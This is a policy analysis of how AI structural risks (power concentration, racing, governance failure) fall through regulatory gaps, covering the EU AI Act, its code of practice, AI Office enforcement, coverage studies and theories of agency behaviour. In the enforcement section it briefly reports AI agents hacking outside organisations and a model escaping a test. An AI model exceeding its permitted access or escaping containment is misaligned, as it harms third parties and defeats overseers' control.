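Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale, for example from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

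Most of this definition is broad enough to cover a structural risk, but the condition about capabilities is not. If one company's model were so far ahead that every bank and hospital had to use it, the company's power would arguably come from the model's capabilities, so that power might count as a systemic risk. If the company reached the same position by buying bankrupt rivals, as Wheeler fears, the model's capabilities would have little to do with it, and the Act's definition probably wouldn't apply, even though the banks and hospitals would be just as dependent.

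Competitive dynamics fit the definition less well, because the pressure on each developer comes from its rivals, not its model. The Act still covers some of the effects of that pressure. For example, a developer that releases a model that helps people build weapons must assess and reduce that risk, even if competition led it to rush the release. Governance failure doesn't fit the definition at all, because a slow or captured regulator is not a capability of a model.

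However, the Act may slow the race without mentioning it. A law that makes every developer test properly removes much of the reason the two companies in the earlier example had to cut tests short, at least for models they want to sell in Europe.

### The code of practice

The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission spent nine months drafting its safety chapter, according to the chairs' statement in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *AI Act Documents*. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, while X signed only the safety chapter and Meta signed none of it. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act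 in some other way.

Signatories must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and incidents;
- loss of control over AI;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

Developers can investigate all four largely by testing a model, much as the security institutes do.

For other risks, the code relies on the company's judgement. Its first appendix sets out five broad types of risk, which match the harms in the Act's definition, and gives examples, including risks to economic security, risks to democratic processes and risks from concentration of power. Signatories have to consider which of these could stem from their model and be systemic. The code's scope therefore includes power concentration, which the British and American institutes' mandates do not. But the company makes the first assessment of whether its own power is a danger, and it has an interest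 in deciding that it isn't. The examples don't include races between developers or failures by regulators.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also applies to general-purpose AI models, not AI systems. A company that owned several leading models and most of the data centres they ran on could assess each model carefully without assessing its combined holdings. In *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, made a related complaint about the code's first draft. It warned that work on the draft's listed risks would leave better-documented risks short of resources, or that developers would handle those risks badly by looking only at models and ignoring their context.

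One provision of the code might help against racing. Signatories accept that they will often need to at least match the state of the art in managing risk, so when one developer invents a better safety test, its rivals may have to adopt it. But developers who are racing may invent fewer such tests.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. The European Commission, which the office belongs to, says the office can demand information and access to models, require a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can't break up a company or cap its market share. Even if the office decided a developer had become too powerful, its remedies would concern the developer's models.

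The office prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its powers when these aren't enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as described by Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most capable models received extra questions about their duties to test models, manage systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Companies that don't answer, or that give misleading answers, can be fined, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

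The office also opened a whistleblower channel. This may become its best source on competitive dynamics, because an employee could report what an assessor can't observe, such as managers cutting a safety test short to beat a rival.

The first big enforcement case under the EU's AI Act concerns something closer to an accident than a structural risk. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, probably in part because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The same exclusion could matter for racing between developers, since they make many of their safety decisions before a release.

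By 6 December the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and formal investigations could have opened that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If officials ask why the companies hadn't contained their agents better, an investigation might uncover a structural cause, as the Uber crash investigation did. Officials could then order better containment, but they couldn't do much about the competition that had made containment seem too slow or expensive.

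The office has some interest in wider developments. In November it briefed the Act's advisory forum on the automation of AI research, as well as on incidents and enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With two of the largest developers already under scrutiny for hacking, a unit of that size seems unlikely to look for risks that the code leaves to companies' judgement.

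### Counting what AI documents cover

Researchers at MIT have tried to measure what AI rules cover beyond the AI Act. They used AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and other governance documents kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In the pilot, described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents.

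The current version gives a document a score of 1 if it doesn't mention a risk, 2 if it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it sets out measures with clear procedures, which typically takes at least a paragraph. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, power concentration is among the five least covered of the 24 risks across the roughly 1,000 documents in the archive, and the security of AI systems is the most covered.

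Hung and colleagues' study of 684 US federal documents uses the same scores. The percentages below, calculated from its counts, compare the three structural risks with two security risks.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of those with detailed measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security of AI systems | 49% | 22% |
| Governance failure | 39% | 40% |
| Competitive dynamics | 37% | 16% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 43% |
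| Power concentration | 3% | 5% |

Federal documents mention competitive dynamics more than twice as often as cyberattacks and weapons, but they are much less likely to propose anything specific to address them. Some of these documents may not treat the AI race as a danger. The coding rules count a document only if it addresses the risk that racing leads to unsafe AI, but a language model applying them could easily mistake a call for America to win the race for a discussion of that risk.

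The apparently high coverage of governance failure is the least trustworthy result in the table. A document should count only if it describes how oversight might fail, not if it just describes setting up oversight. In an older version of the project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the researchers wrote that the language model handled this category too poorly for them to use its high ranking. They have since changed the scale and the prompts, but they still warn of the same bias.

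The figure for power concentration is more convincing because the model tends to overstate coverage, so it is unlikely to have missed hundreds of documents that address the problem. It could still have missed some that use different terms. For example, a bill that gives universities cheap access to computing power might weaken the largest AI companies' advantage without mentioning concentration of power.

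The count also weights all documents equally, so a minor training bill counts as much as a major executive order. Many of the documents are not in force. In the wider archive, only 44% of those classed as binding law were in force, 43% were defunct and 12% were proposals, according to a summary by learnbydoingwithsteven (2026) in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. The federal study stops at 20 January 2026, so it omits that year's executive orders on model deployment and "super intelligence".

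### How company policies compare with laws

For a smaller comparison, published on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 laws, declarations, voluntary frameworks and company safety policies on 29 kinds of risk. A document scored 0 if it didn't mention a risk, 1 if it only acknowledged it, 2 if it contained specific provisions, and 3 if audits, penalties or an oversight body backed up those provisions. The average score was 0.64.

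| Category | All 21 documents | Anthropic's policy | Google DeepMind's policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Governance and institutions | 0.85 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Economic and systemic risks | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The category for governance and institutions mixes two of the three structural risks, regulatory capture and concentration among AI developers. The post gives no separate score for the third, racing. The two company policies score much higher on security than on the other categories. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* suggests, plausibly, that this is because safe products help a company grow, while no company will write binding rules against its own dominance.

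Companies have sometimes made broader promises. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. But the charter gave outsiders no power to enforce either promise.

Franklin's scores are rougher evidence than the MIT counts. One person chose the documents, partly for their prominence, and scored them. The EU AI Act scores only 0.5 on security and conflict, but that result depends on whether its code of practice, which covers cyber offence and weapons, counts as part of the Act. Franklin also writes that no company policy scored 3 on any risk, which contradicts the reported average of 2.3, since the highest possible score would then be 2. Across all 21 documents, governance scores higher than security,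 which doesn't support the simple view that rules cover security and neglect everything structural.

A high score also can't show whether a company will keep its policy under pressure. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Outside reviewers graded the companies for the index, and the best grade for a safety framework was B-.

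These conditions bring competitive dynamics into the policies. They can be useful, because if two developers each promise to pause provided the other does, both can pause without falling behind the other, which an unconditional promise by one of them can't achieve. But each would need to know that the other had paused, and a company can't inspect its rival. Without an outside body to check, such a condition mostly gives a company a reason to continue.

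### Does a count of AI documents miss the law that matters?

A serious objection to the MIT counts is that AGORA normally leaves out general laws that affect AI without addressing it directly. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, for example, but Hung and colleagues found that only 20% of the federal documents on AI fraud and manipulation mention the financial sector. Finance had the widest gap between vulnerability and coverage of the 14 sectors in the study. Yet banks are among the most heavily regulated companies in America, and fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI. A sector with a low count can therefore still be subject to a great deal of law, as the researchers acknowledge.

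The objection is probably strongest for power concentration. Competition law applies to AI companies like any others, and the EU also has special rules for large digital platforms under the Digital Markets Act. Tech Policy Press reports that in 2026 the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under this Act, which isn't specific to AI. Only one US federal AI document contains detailed measures on power concentration, but this is weak evidence that American authorities can't act against it, since competition law already covers AI companies.

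General law does less about racing. Liability law can make a developer pay for the harm a rushed product causes, and the EU's 2024 product liability directive explicitly covers software. This gives developers a reason to be careful, but usually only injured people can sue, and only once they can show what injured them. When safety margins shrink gradually across the industry, there is no obvious victim until something goes wrong. Courts, auditors and parliamentary committees can check for governance failure by examining an AI regulator under the same rules as any other public body, but they may lack the expertise to notice that it is falling behind.

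The counts are better evidence of who is assigned to watch for these risks than of who has the authority to act on them. General laws often supply authority, but a legislature that wanted an agency to track power in the AI industry would probably say so in a document about AI, and very few federal documents mention the subject. The exception would be an agency with a standing duty to monitor all markets, which might already have the task even if its mandate never mentions AI.

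## Why can a risk that touches many agencies end up with none?

General laws already give many agencies some authority over AI companies, but a structural risk can still go unaddressed if each agency with the power to act leaves it to the others. Legal scholars studied this problem long before AI became a political issue, mostly using American examples.

### The regulatory commons

*Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (Buzbee, 2003) gave the name "regulatory commons" to problems that each regulator leaves to the others because many of them could act. The name comes from the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture each graze too many animals on it. In a regulatory commons, regulators share an opportunity to regulate, and each uses it too little.

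This typically happens when a harm doesn't match any agency's boundaries, as with urban sprawl. Transport departments build the roads, towns decide where people may build houses, and water companies extend the pipes, but nobody is responsible for the shape of the region. A town that restricts building loses tax revenue and angers landowners, while its neighbours share the benefit of emptier roads, and developers may build in the next town instead.

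The town's position illustrates Buzbee's reasons for why regulators avoid such problems. People are unlikely to blame any one regulator for the existing situation. A regulator that acts can't control the others, whose decisions may make its rules ineffective, and it has to share the credit for any success. Residents who dislike sprawl don't know which office to complain to, so no office faces much pressure. Buzbee contrasts this with prominent theories in which officials regulate too much.

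### Overlap, underlap and shared space

A gap can also open because no agency has legal authority over a risk. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) develops a distinction from Gersen's 2006 article between overlap, where two agencies have authority over the same matter, and "underlap", where neither does. A regulatory commons is mostly a problem of overlap, since the authority exists but nobody uses it.

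In practice it can be hard to tell overlap from underlap, because a vague law may leave it unclear whether two agencies have authority over a problem or none does. An agency that wants to avoid a problem can then say that it lacks authority. Until the Supreme Court ruled otherwise in 2007, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) insisted that it could not regulate greenhouse gases. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco. It claimed the authority in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it did not have it.

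Overlap can also be useful as insurance. If two inspectors each miss 10% of faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only 1% of them. But Gersen points out that agencies, unlike engine parts, can react to each other. An inspector who knows that a colleague will check the same machine may look less carefully. Legislators often see only the joint result and can't tell who did less. Gersen describes a model by the political scientist Michael Ting in which this free-riding does the most damage when the agencies share the legislature's aims, presumably because an agency that wants the same result will let another produce it.

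Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, prefer the term "shared regulatory space", because agencies with overlapping powers seldom do exactly the same thing. They distinguish four arrangements:

- Several agencies have essentially the same function. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce US antitrust law.
- Agencies have related functions in separate areas. The Agriculture Department regulates meat and poultry, the FDA regulates most other food, and 15 federal agencies play some part in food safety.
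- Agencies with different missions have to cooperate. Border patrols cross land that other agencies manage for conservation.
- Several agencies must all agree. Any one of them can block a power line across federal land.

Congress often creates shared authority piecemeal, and Freeman and Rossi think the result "may be something no one would vote for again". It can still suit individual legislators, who can claim credit for successes and blame agencies they don't oversee for failures. Shared authority is also common, as the average US law delegates powers to almost three executive agencies, according to figures cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*.

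### How likely is it that nobody acts?

The volunteer's dilemma, a model from game theory, gives a rough idea of how the number of agencies matters. Suppose any one of *n* agencies could deal with a problem alone. Every agency gains *b* if anyone acts, but an agency that acts also loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. They decide at the same time, without consulting each other.

Let *q* be the probability that any given agency stays out. An agency that acts gets *b − c* for certain. An agency that stays out gets *b* unless all the others stay out too, which happens with probability *q*^(*n*−1), so on average it gets *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). If all agencies behave alike, these two payoffs must be equal in equilibrium, since otherwise every agency would pick the better option. Therefore:

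*b − c = b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), which gives *q*^(*n*−1) = *c/b*, and so *q* = (*c/b*)^(1/(*n*−1)).

The probability that all *n* agencies stay out is *q*^*n*, or (*c/b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). The table shows this probability for different numbers of agencies and different costs. A single agency always acts in this model, because its benefit exceeds its cost.

| Number of agencies | Cost is 10% of benefit | Cost is 50% of benefit | Cost is 90% of benefit |
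| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 25% | 81% |
| 5 | 6% | 42% | 88% |
| 10 | 8% | 46% | 89% |

Adding agencies makes it more likely that nobody acts. When the task is expensive, most of that increase comes from adding the second agency. But cost matters more than the number of agencies, because the probability that nobody acts stays below the cost-to-benefit ratio, *c/b*, however many there are. Two agencies will therefore probably leave an expensive task undone, even though five would probably complete a cheap one.

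The model also has equilibria in which only one agency acts. If everyone expects a particular agency to act, that agency does best by acting and the others do best by staying out. A law that named a lead agency could therefore close the gap without creating new powers.

The most important way real agencies differ from this model is that *b* is the benefit to the agency, not to the public. If Buzbee is right that regulators get little credit for acting and little blame for doing nothing, the cost of acting may exceed *b*. Then even a lone agency would stay out, and naming a lead agency would achieve little unless someone also funded it or held it to account.

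One volunteer may not be enough either, since each agency may have authority over only part of the problem. But agencies talk to each other, which should make it easier to agree on a volunteer. *When we walk in the White House* reports that most policymaking between agencies is voluntary rather than ordered by Congress or the president. This counts against the pessimistic version of the theory, though cooperation can be slow. In 2010 Congress restricted banks' trading for their own profit, under the Volcker rule, and left five agencies to write the details, which they finished in December 2013. A press report cited by Weaver (2014) had described the rule as "mired in policy tangles".

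Finally, the model assumes that an agency benefits equally no matter which agency acts. But an agency that expects acting to bring it a larger budget or more authority may want to act first.

### Mortgages and swaps before 2008

According to Freeman and Rossi, American financial regulation before the 2008 crisis was organised by sector, with five federal agencies each playing a different role. Critics called the system both duplicative and inadequate, because a single product could have several regulators while some non-bank financial companies had none. Nobody dealt with the risks of the new financial conglomerates.

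Risky mortgages came closest to a regulatory commons. Lenders made home loans to people who were unlikely to be able to repay them, then sold the loans to investors. Federal bank regulators each supervised some of the lenders, the states licensed others, and the Federal Trade Commission could sue over deceptive lending. Independent mortgage companies, which no federal agency routinely examined, made roughly half of the riskier, or subprime, loans. Since 1994, the Federal Reserve had been able to ban unfair terms for every lender, but it didn't adopt broad rules until July 2008, after house prices had fallen sharply.

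A regulator that tightened its own rules would have pushed business towards lenders supervised by another agency. Lenders could also change regulators. In 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, moved its bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the companies it supervised. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, suggest that more overlap might have helped, since a company can't escape a strict regulator that keeps its authority over it. If so, the number of agencies doesn't fully explain the gap.

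The regulatory commons doesn't fully explain the Federal Reserve's inaction, though. The Fed's authority covered all lenders, so it didn't risk losing them to another regulator. Its leaders at the time also distrusted regulation and might have left the mortgage market alone even if they had been solely responsible for it.

The gap in oversight of credit default swaps had a different cause. The seller of such a swap collects regular fees and, like an insurer, promises to pay the buyer if a borrower defaults. In 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) asked for public comments on whether privately traded contracts of this kind needed more regulation. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publicly opposed the inquiry. Congress temporarily blocked new rules, then in 2000 put most of these contracts outside the authority of both the CFTC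 and the SEC.

The CFTC volunteered to do the work, and the other agencies stopped it. The volunteer's dilemma can't explain this, because in that model the others would have been glad to let the CFTC act. Congress then replaced the disputed overlap in authority with a gap that no agency covered.

The insurance company AIG sold swaps covering hundreds of billions of dollars of debt. State regulators supervised its insurance businesses, but New York's regulator had concluded in 2000 that such swaps weren't insurance. The gap in oversight was only partial. AIG owned a savings bank, so the Office of Thrift Supervision could examine the whole group, but it failed to use this authority well. Its acting director later told Congress that the agency had not foreseen how dangerous the swaps were. By September 2008 AIG couldn't pay what it owed its customers, and the Federal Reserve lent it up to $85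 billion. Congress set up a council in 2010 to look for risks of this kind.

### When do agencies compete for a problem?

Agencies sometimes fight to take on a problem, which is hard to explain if agencies avoid work. The Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes a court dispute between the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the CFTC over jurisdiction. FERC had fined a trader $30 million for manipulating natural gas prices through futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a later date. The CFTC argued that only it could police futures markets, and won in 2013.

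Gersen suggests that Congress might leave boundaries vague on purpose, so that agencies develop expertise in the hope of gaining jurisdiction. But the agencies may then race to be first instead of taking the time to get things right. He also notes that research gives only mixed support to the idea that agencies always want to grow, since a new task can bring controversy or conflict with other agencies.

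In *Duplicative Delegations* (2011), Marisam found that US law often gives two agencies the same authority, mostly by accident or as a by-product of other aims. Freeman and Rossi report his view that agencies most often respond by leaving such authority unused. This creates a gap only when every agency with the authority holds back. If one holds back because another is already doing the job, the public is still protected and companies face only one set of rules.

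The table compares five problems by whether there was a specific company, person or market to pursue, and whether one agency could have dealt with most of the problem.

| Problem | What agencies did | Specific target? | Was one agency enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulation of gas futures | FERC and the CFTC both claimed it | Yes, a trader | Yes |
| Futures based on securities | The SEC and the CFTC both claimed them | Yes, a defined market | Yes |
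| Tobacco | The FDA denied authority, then claimed it | Yes, a few large manufacturers | Largely |
| Risky mortgages | Several agencies had some authority but did little | No, thousands of lenders and brokers | Possibly the Federal Reserve |
| Greenhouse gases | The EPA denied authority | No, millions of sources | No |

Agencies competed for the two problems that had a clear target and needed only one agency. Tobacco also had a clear target, yet the FDA avoided regulating it for decades, so these features evidently aren't enough when the industry is powerful. How an agency sees its mission probably matters too. Five well-known cases can't establish a rule, and someone could choose others that fit less well, but they are a reasonable basis for predictions about AI.

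### What this predicts for the three AI risks

Agencies are least likely to take responsibility for competitive dynamics. If a national regulator made its own developers slow down, it would take the blame for lost business and perhaps for letting another country get ahead, while people everywhere would share the gain in safety. The regulator would probably lose more than it gained, so having fewer agencies or naming a lead would not be enough.

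Regulators are likely to be much more willing to investigate accidents that racing contributed to than racing itself, because an accident has victims and a company to question. The EU AI Office's inquiry into hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents fits this prediction. So does Hung and colleagues' count, which found that many federal documents mention competitive dynamics but few set out detailed measures. The prediction would be wrong if several national agencies began competing to measure whether rivalry was shortening safety tests, without a new law requiring them to.

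Agencies will probably claim some parts of the power concentration problem and not others. A merger attracts competition authorities because it has named parties and a deadline. An economy's growing dependence on one AI supplier looks more like a regulatory commons. Bank regulators could count the banks that rely on the supplier, health regulators could count the hospitals, and a defence ministry could check its own contracts, but none of them would have to add up the results. Counting takes little effort, so the volunteer's dilemma suggests that someone may well do it. Reducing the supplier's power would take far more legal work and meet far more political opposition, so studies of the problem should appear well before anyone acts on it.

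However, some evidence counts against calling power concentration a commons. If many agencies had noticed the problem and were waiting for each other to act, they would probably mention it often, but only 3% of the federal documents do. The agencies may be relying on general competition law, or most of them may not have thought about the problem.

Auditors and legislative committees will probably take up a governance failure once something has visibly gone wrong, because they gain credit by finding fault with other public bodies and a failed regulator is a clear target. Before then, the agencies best placed to notice that a regulator is too slow or too close to the industry are often those that work with it, and they have little to gain from saying so publicly. A failure to create a regulator at all is even less likely to be taken up, because auditors then have no agency to examine.

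## Why do agencies with room to act keep to narrow tasks?

Agencies sometimes decline work even when no other agency is likely to do it, so free-riding can't fully explain a gap. The British and American security institutes, for example, could monitor some structural risks without a new law. Research on bureaucracy suggests that agencies pass up such opportunities partly to protect their autonomy and reputation, and partly because their overseers reward other work.

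### Turf and reputation

In *Bureaucracy*, a study of American government, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) argues that each agency builds its culture around its critical tasks. Official goals are often too vague to guide anyone's work, such as "Promote the long-range security and well-being of the United States", an example from davekasten's review of the book on the forum LessWrong. Staff therefore form their own idea of what the agency is for, based on what they do every day. According to The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012), executives in Wilson's account try to preserve the agency's autonomy, struggle to get resources and guard its turf, which is the tasks and jurisdiction that the agency regards as its own and defends against other agencies.

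Wilson thought that agency executives usually value their agency's autonomy more than its size, and so often refuse new tasks. A task is unattractive if another agency already does something similar, because the two will have to negotiate and can obstruct each other. It is also unattractive if it needs different skills from the agency's main work or divides the agency's supporters.

The FBI long concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings and neglected drug dealing and other organised crime. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) repeats Wilson's explanation that robberies and kidnappings were easier to investigate and prosecute, while drug cases brought a risk of corruption and scandal.

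If the American institute studied market power, it would work alongside the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have enforced competition law for more than a century. Wilson's account implies that the institute's leaders would rather avoid this, but that is an inference about their motives. The British institute has explained its own choices differently, saying that it studies societal impacts closely linked to what AI systems can do.

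Daniel Carpenter, another political scientist, emphasises reputation. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of FDA drug regulation, he describes an agency's reputation as what its audiences believe about its distinctive abilities and duties. These audiences include legislators, companies, courts and professionals. They may judge an agency by its results, its expertise, its ethics or the fairness of its procedures, and it can't always please every audience.

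In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. The episode greatly improved the FDA's reputation, and in 1962 Congress gave it the power to demand proof that new drugs work. Concern for reputation can therefore lead an agency to expand, provided the new work draws on what people already trust it to do.

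This fits the British institute fairly well. It is known for testing models, and it has moved on to testing the systems that companies use to monitor their AI agents. A finding that one of those companies had become too powerful would be much riskier for its reputation, because no experiment could settle the argument that followed.

### When overseers can measure only part of the work

Agencies might also keep to narrow tasks because their overseers can see some results more easily than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents an economic model of this problem. In one of its examples, teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores might work harder but spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure.

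In a simple version of the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, *t* and *s*. The worker's cost, *C*(*t* + *s*), depends only on total effort. The employer has a measure of the first task, *x* = *t* + *ε*, where *ε* is random error, but has no measure of the second. The employer pays *αx* + *β*, where *α* is the reward for measured performance and *β* is a fixed wage.

An extra unit of effort is equally hard for the worker on either task, but it earns *α* on average on the first task and nothing on the second. If *α* is greater than zero, a worker who cares only about pay and effort will therefore spend no time on the second task.

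As an invented example, suppose a security institute has ten units of effort to divide between testing models (*t*) and studying structural risks (*s*), and the value to the public is √*t* + √*s*. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort on a task adds less value than the one before.

| Effort on testing | Effort on structural work | Value to the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
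| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

If ministers reward only testing, all ten units go there and the value is 3.16. An even split between testing and structural work would produce 4.47. Moving a single unit to structural work would achieve almost two-thirds of that gain, but this assumes the first unit is very useful. In practice, one economist without data or colleagues might achieve little.

Ministers could stop rewarding test results and fund the institute at a flat rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage is best when the job is worthless without the unmeasured task. They assume that people will do some work without a bonus and, if neither task earns one, will divide their time as the employer asks.

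In the example above, testing alone is still worth something, so whether flat funding is better depends on how much effort the institute would make without the reward. If it made *x* units and split them evenly, the value would be 2√(*x*/2), or √(2*x*), which exceeds √10 when *x* is greater than 5. If we compare only the value of the work and not the effort it takes, flat funding would therefore be better as long as the institute still did more than half as much work as it would with the reward.

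Another solution is to separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two identical workers should make only one of them responsible for each task. One worker should get the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, and the other should get the rest, with weaker rewards. This supports leaving the institutes to test models and giving structural risks to another body.

However, Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks. A factory worker, for example, can always work faster by doing worse work. Testing and competitive dynamics are also hard to separate, because testers may be the people best placed to notice when a developer allows less time for tests.

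### Timber and spotted owls

Biber applies this reasoning to government agencies, which seldom pay bonuses but respond to budgets, unpleasant hearings and changes in their jurisdiction. He argues that an agency will tend to neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. This can happen even if the agency wants exactly what the legislature wants.

His main example is the US Forest Service. Congress originally told it to protect water supplies and produce timber, then in 1960 and 1976 added or strengthened other goals, including wildlife and recreation. Logging in the national forests nevertheless reached record levels in the 1980s. Biologists had warned in the 1970s that logging old forests threatened the spotted owl, but the service was slow to collect information about the bird.

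President Reagan and the congressional committees that controlled the agency's budget were also pressing for more timber, so the case doesn't prove that measurement was the cause. But it shows that a broader mandate may change little if an agency's funders still want the old work.

Some goals are hard to measure for technical reasons, such as the difficulty of counting a rare and secretive species, and others because people disagree about values. Surveys of wilderness-quality federal land in Utah ranged from 3.4 million acres to more than 9 million, partly because the federal land agency and environmental groups disagreed about what qualified. Counting the hospitals that depend on one AI supplier is mostly a technical problem, but deciding whether the supplier's power has become uncheckable depends more on values.

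Biber thinks an agency's culture often makes it harder to develop better measures. Government pay is relatively low, so agencies attract people by offering a clear mission, and they recruit from professions suited to it. A security institute that hires mainly machine-learning engineers will probably be better at inventing new tests for AI models than measures of political power.

### The Department of Homeland Security

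The US Department of Homeland Security, created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, shows how making security the priority can affect an agency's other work. The department combined 22 existing agencies, including the Coast Guard, which guards ports but also inspects ships, limits oil spills and protects fish stocks.

President George W. Bush first opposed creating a homeland security department, then proposed one far larger than anyone else had suggested. In *Crisis Bureaucracy*, Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) argue that he changed his mind partly to avoid losing a major battle in Congress. More importantly, they argue, he used the merger to pursue domestic aims unrelated to security. The agencies received new security duties without a promise of more money, so they had to take resources from their older duties.

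Members of Congress saw the danger, and a House committee voted to keep the Coast Guard out of the department. The final law included clauses to protect the Coast Guard's older missions, but it also let the department's secretary shift resources. *Running Aground* (Cuéllar, 2007) reports what happened to the agencies' other work.

| Measure | Change | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the department's resources for non-security missions | From 40% to 10% | 2003 to 2006 |
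| Coast Guard hours protecting marine life | Down 33% | Year to March 2003, compared with before the attacks |
| Coast Guard hours on marine safety | Down 43% | Same |
| Coast Guard hours on environmental protection | Down 64% | Same |
| Coast Guard spending on environmental protection | From over $250 million to under $150 million a year | 2001 to 2005 |

The merger can't have caused most of the fall in hours, because the Coast Guard joined the department only in March 2003. The attacks and the new duties that followed are a better explanation, although the merger may have made the changes harder to reverse. Before the merger, the Coast Guard issued about one economically significant safety or environmental rule a year, but it issued none between the merger and Cuéllar's report in 2007.

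The fall from 40% to 10% is also approximate. *The Two Faces of DHS* points out that no official definition separates homeland security from the department's other work, so officials may have relabelled some activities. But the department's regular budget was nearly flat, and a fall that large probably involved real cuts.

Official performance measures could hide such cuts. The Coast Guard judged its protection of marine life by the share of fishermen obeying the rules, but it counted only the boats it boarded. If it boarded fewer boats, its score could stay high while illegal fishing increased.

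It is uncertain how deliberately the president's team weakened the older missions, and Cohen and colleagues leave that question to historians. They point out that the White House considered adding the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration, which they think makes little sense unless it wanted to affect the agencies' other work. But terrorists had just used aircraft as weapons and might have attacked a nuclear plant, so there was also an obvious security reason to add them.

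A focus on security doesn't always keep an agency to narrow tasks. President Franklin Roosevelt's administration set up a Federal Security Agency in 1939, when "security" could also mean health and welfare. *‘Securing’ the Nation* (Cuéllar, 2009) describes how officials used this ambiguity to build support for social programmes and regulation. A British minister could similarly argue that dependence on a single AI supplier is a security problem. The work an institute's funders expect from it matters more than the word "security" in its name.

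### Access and budgets

Security institutes depend on AI companies for access and on politicians for money, and both dependencies give them reasons to keep to testing. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, described CAISI's funding as precarious and proposed building on its voluntary agreements with developers. The memo called for a much larger center with an operating budget of $67–155 million a year, but its core functions would still have been evaluating models, warning the president about emergencies and doing technical research.

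The White House's 2027 budget request also favoured measurable work. According to IFP, it asked for $27 million for CAISI, adding $16 million to a base of $11 million. The extra money was for rapid testing of advanced models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. These purposes did not include studying power concentration or how racing affects safety.

The voluntary access and the budget request are documented, but their influence on what the institutes choose to study is inferred. A company might become less cooperative if an institute used what it learned during testing to argue that the company was too powerful. An institute's leaders might avoid the subject for that reason, even if no one threatened them. They might equally avoid it because they think it isn't their job.

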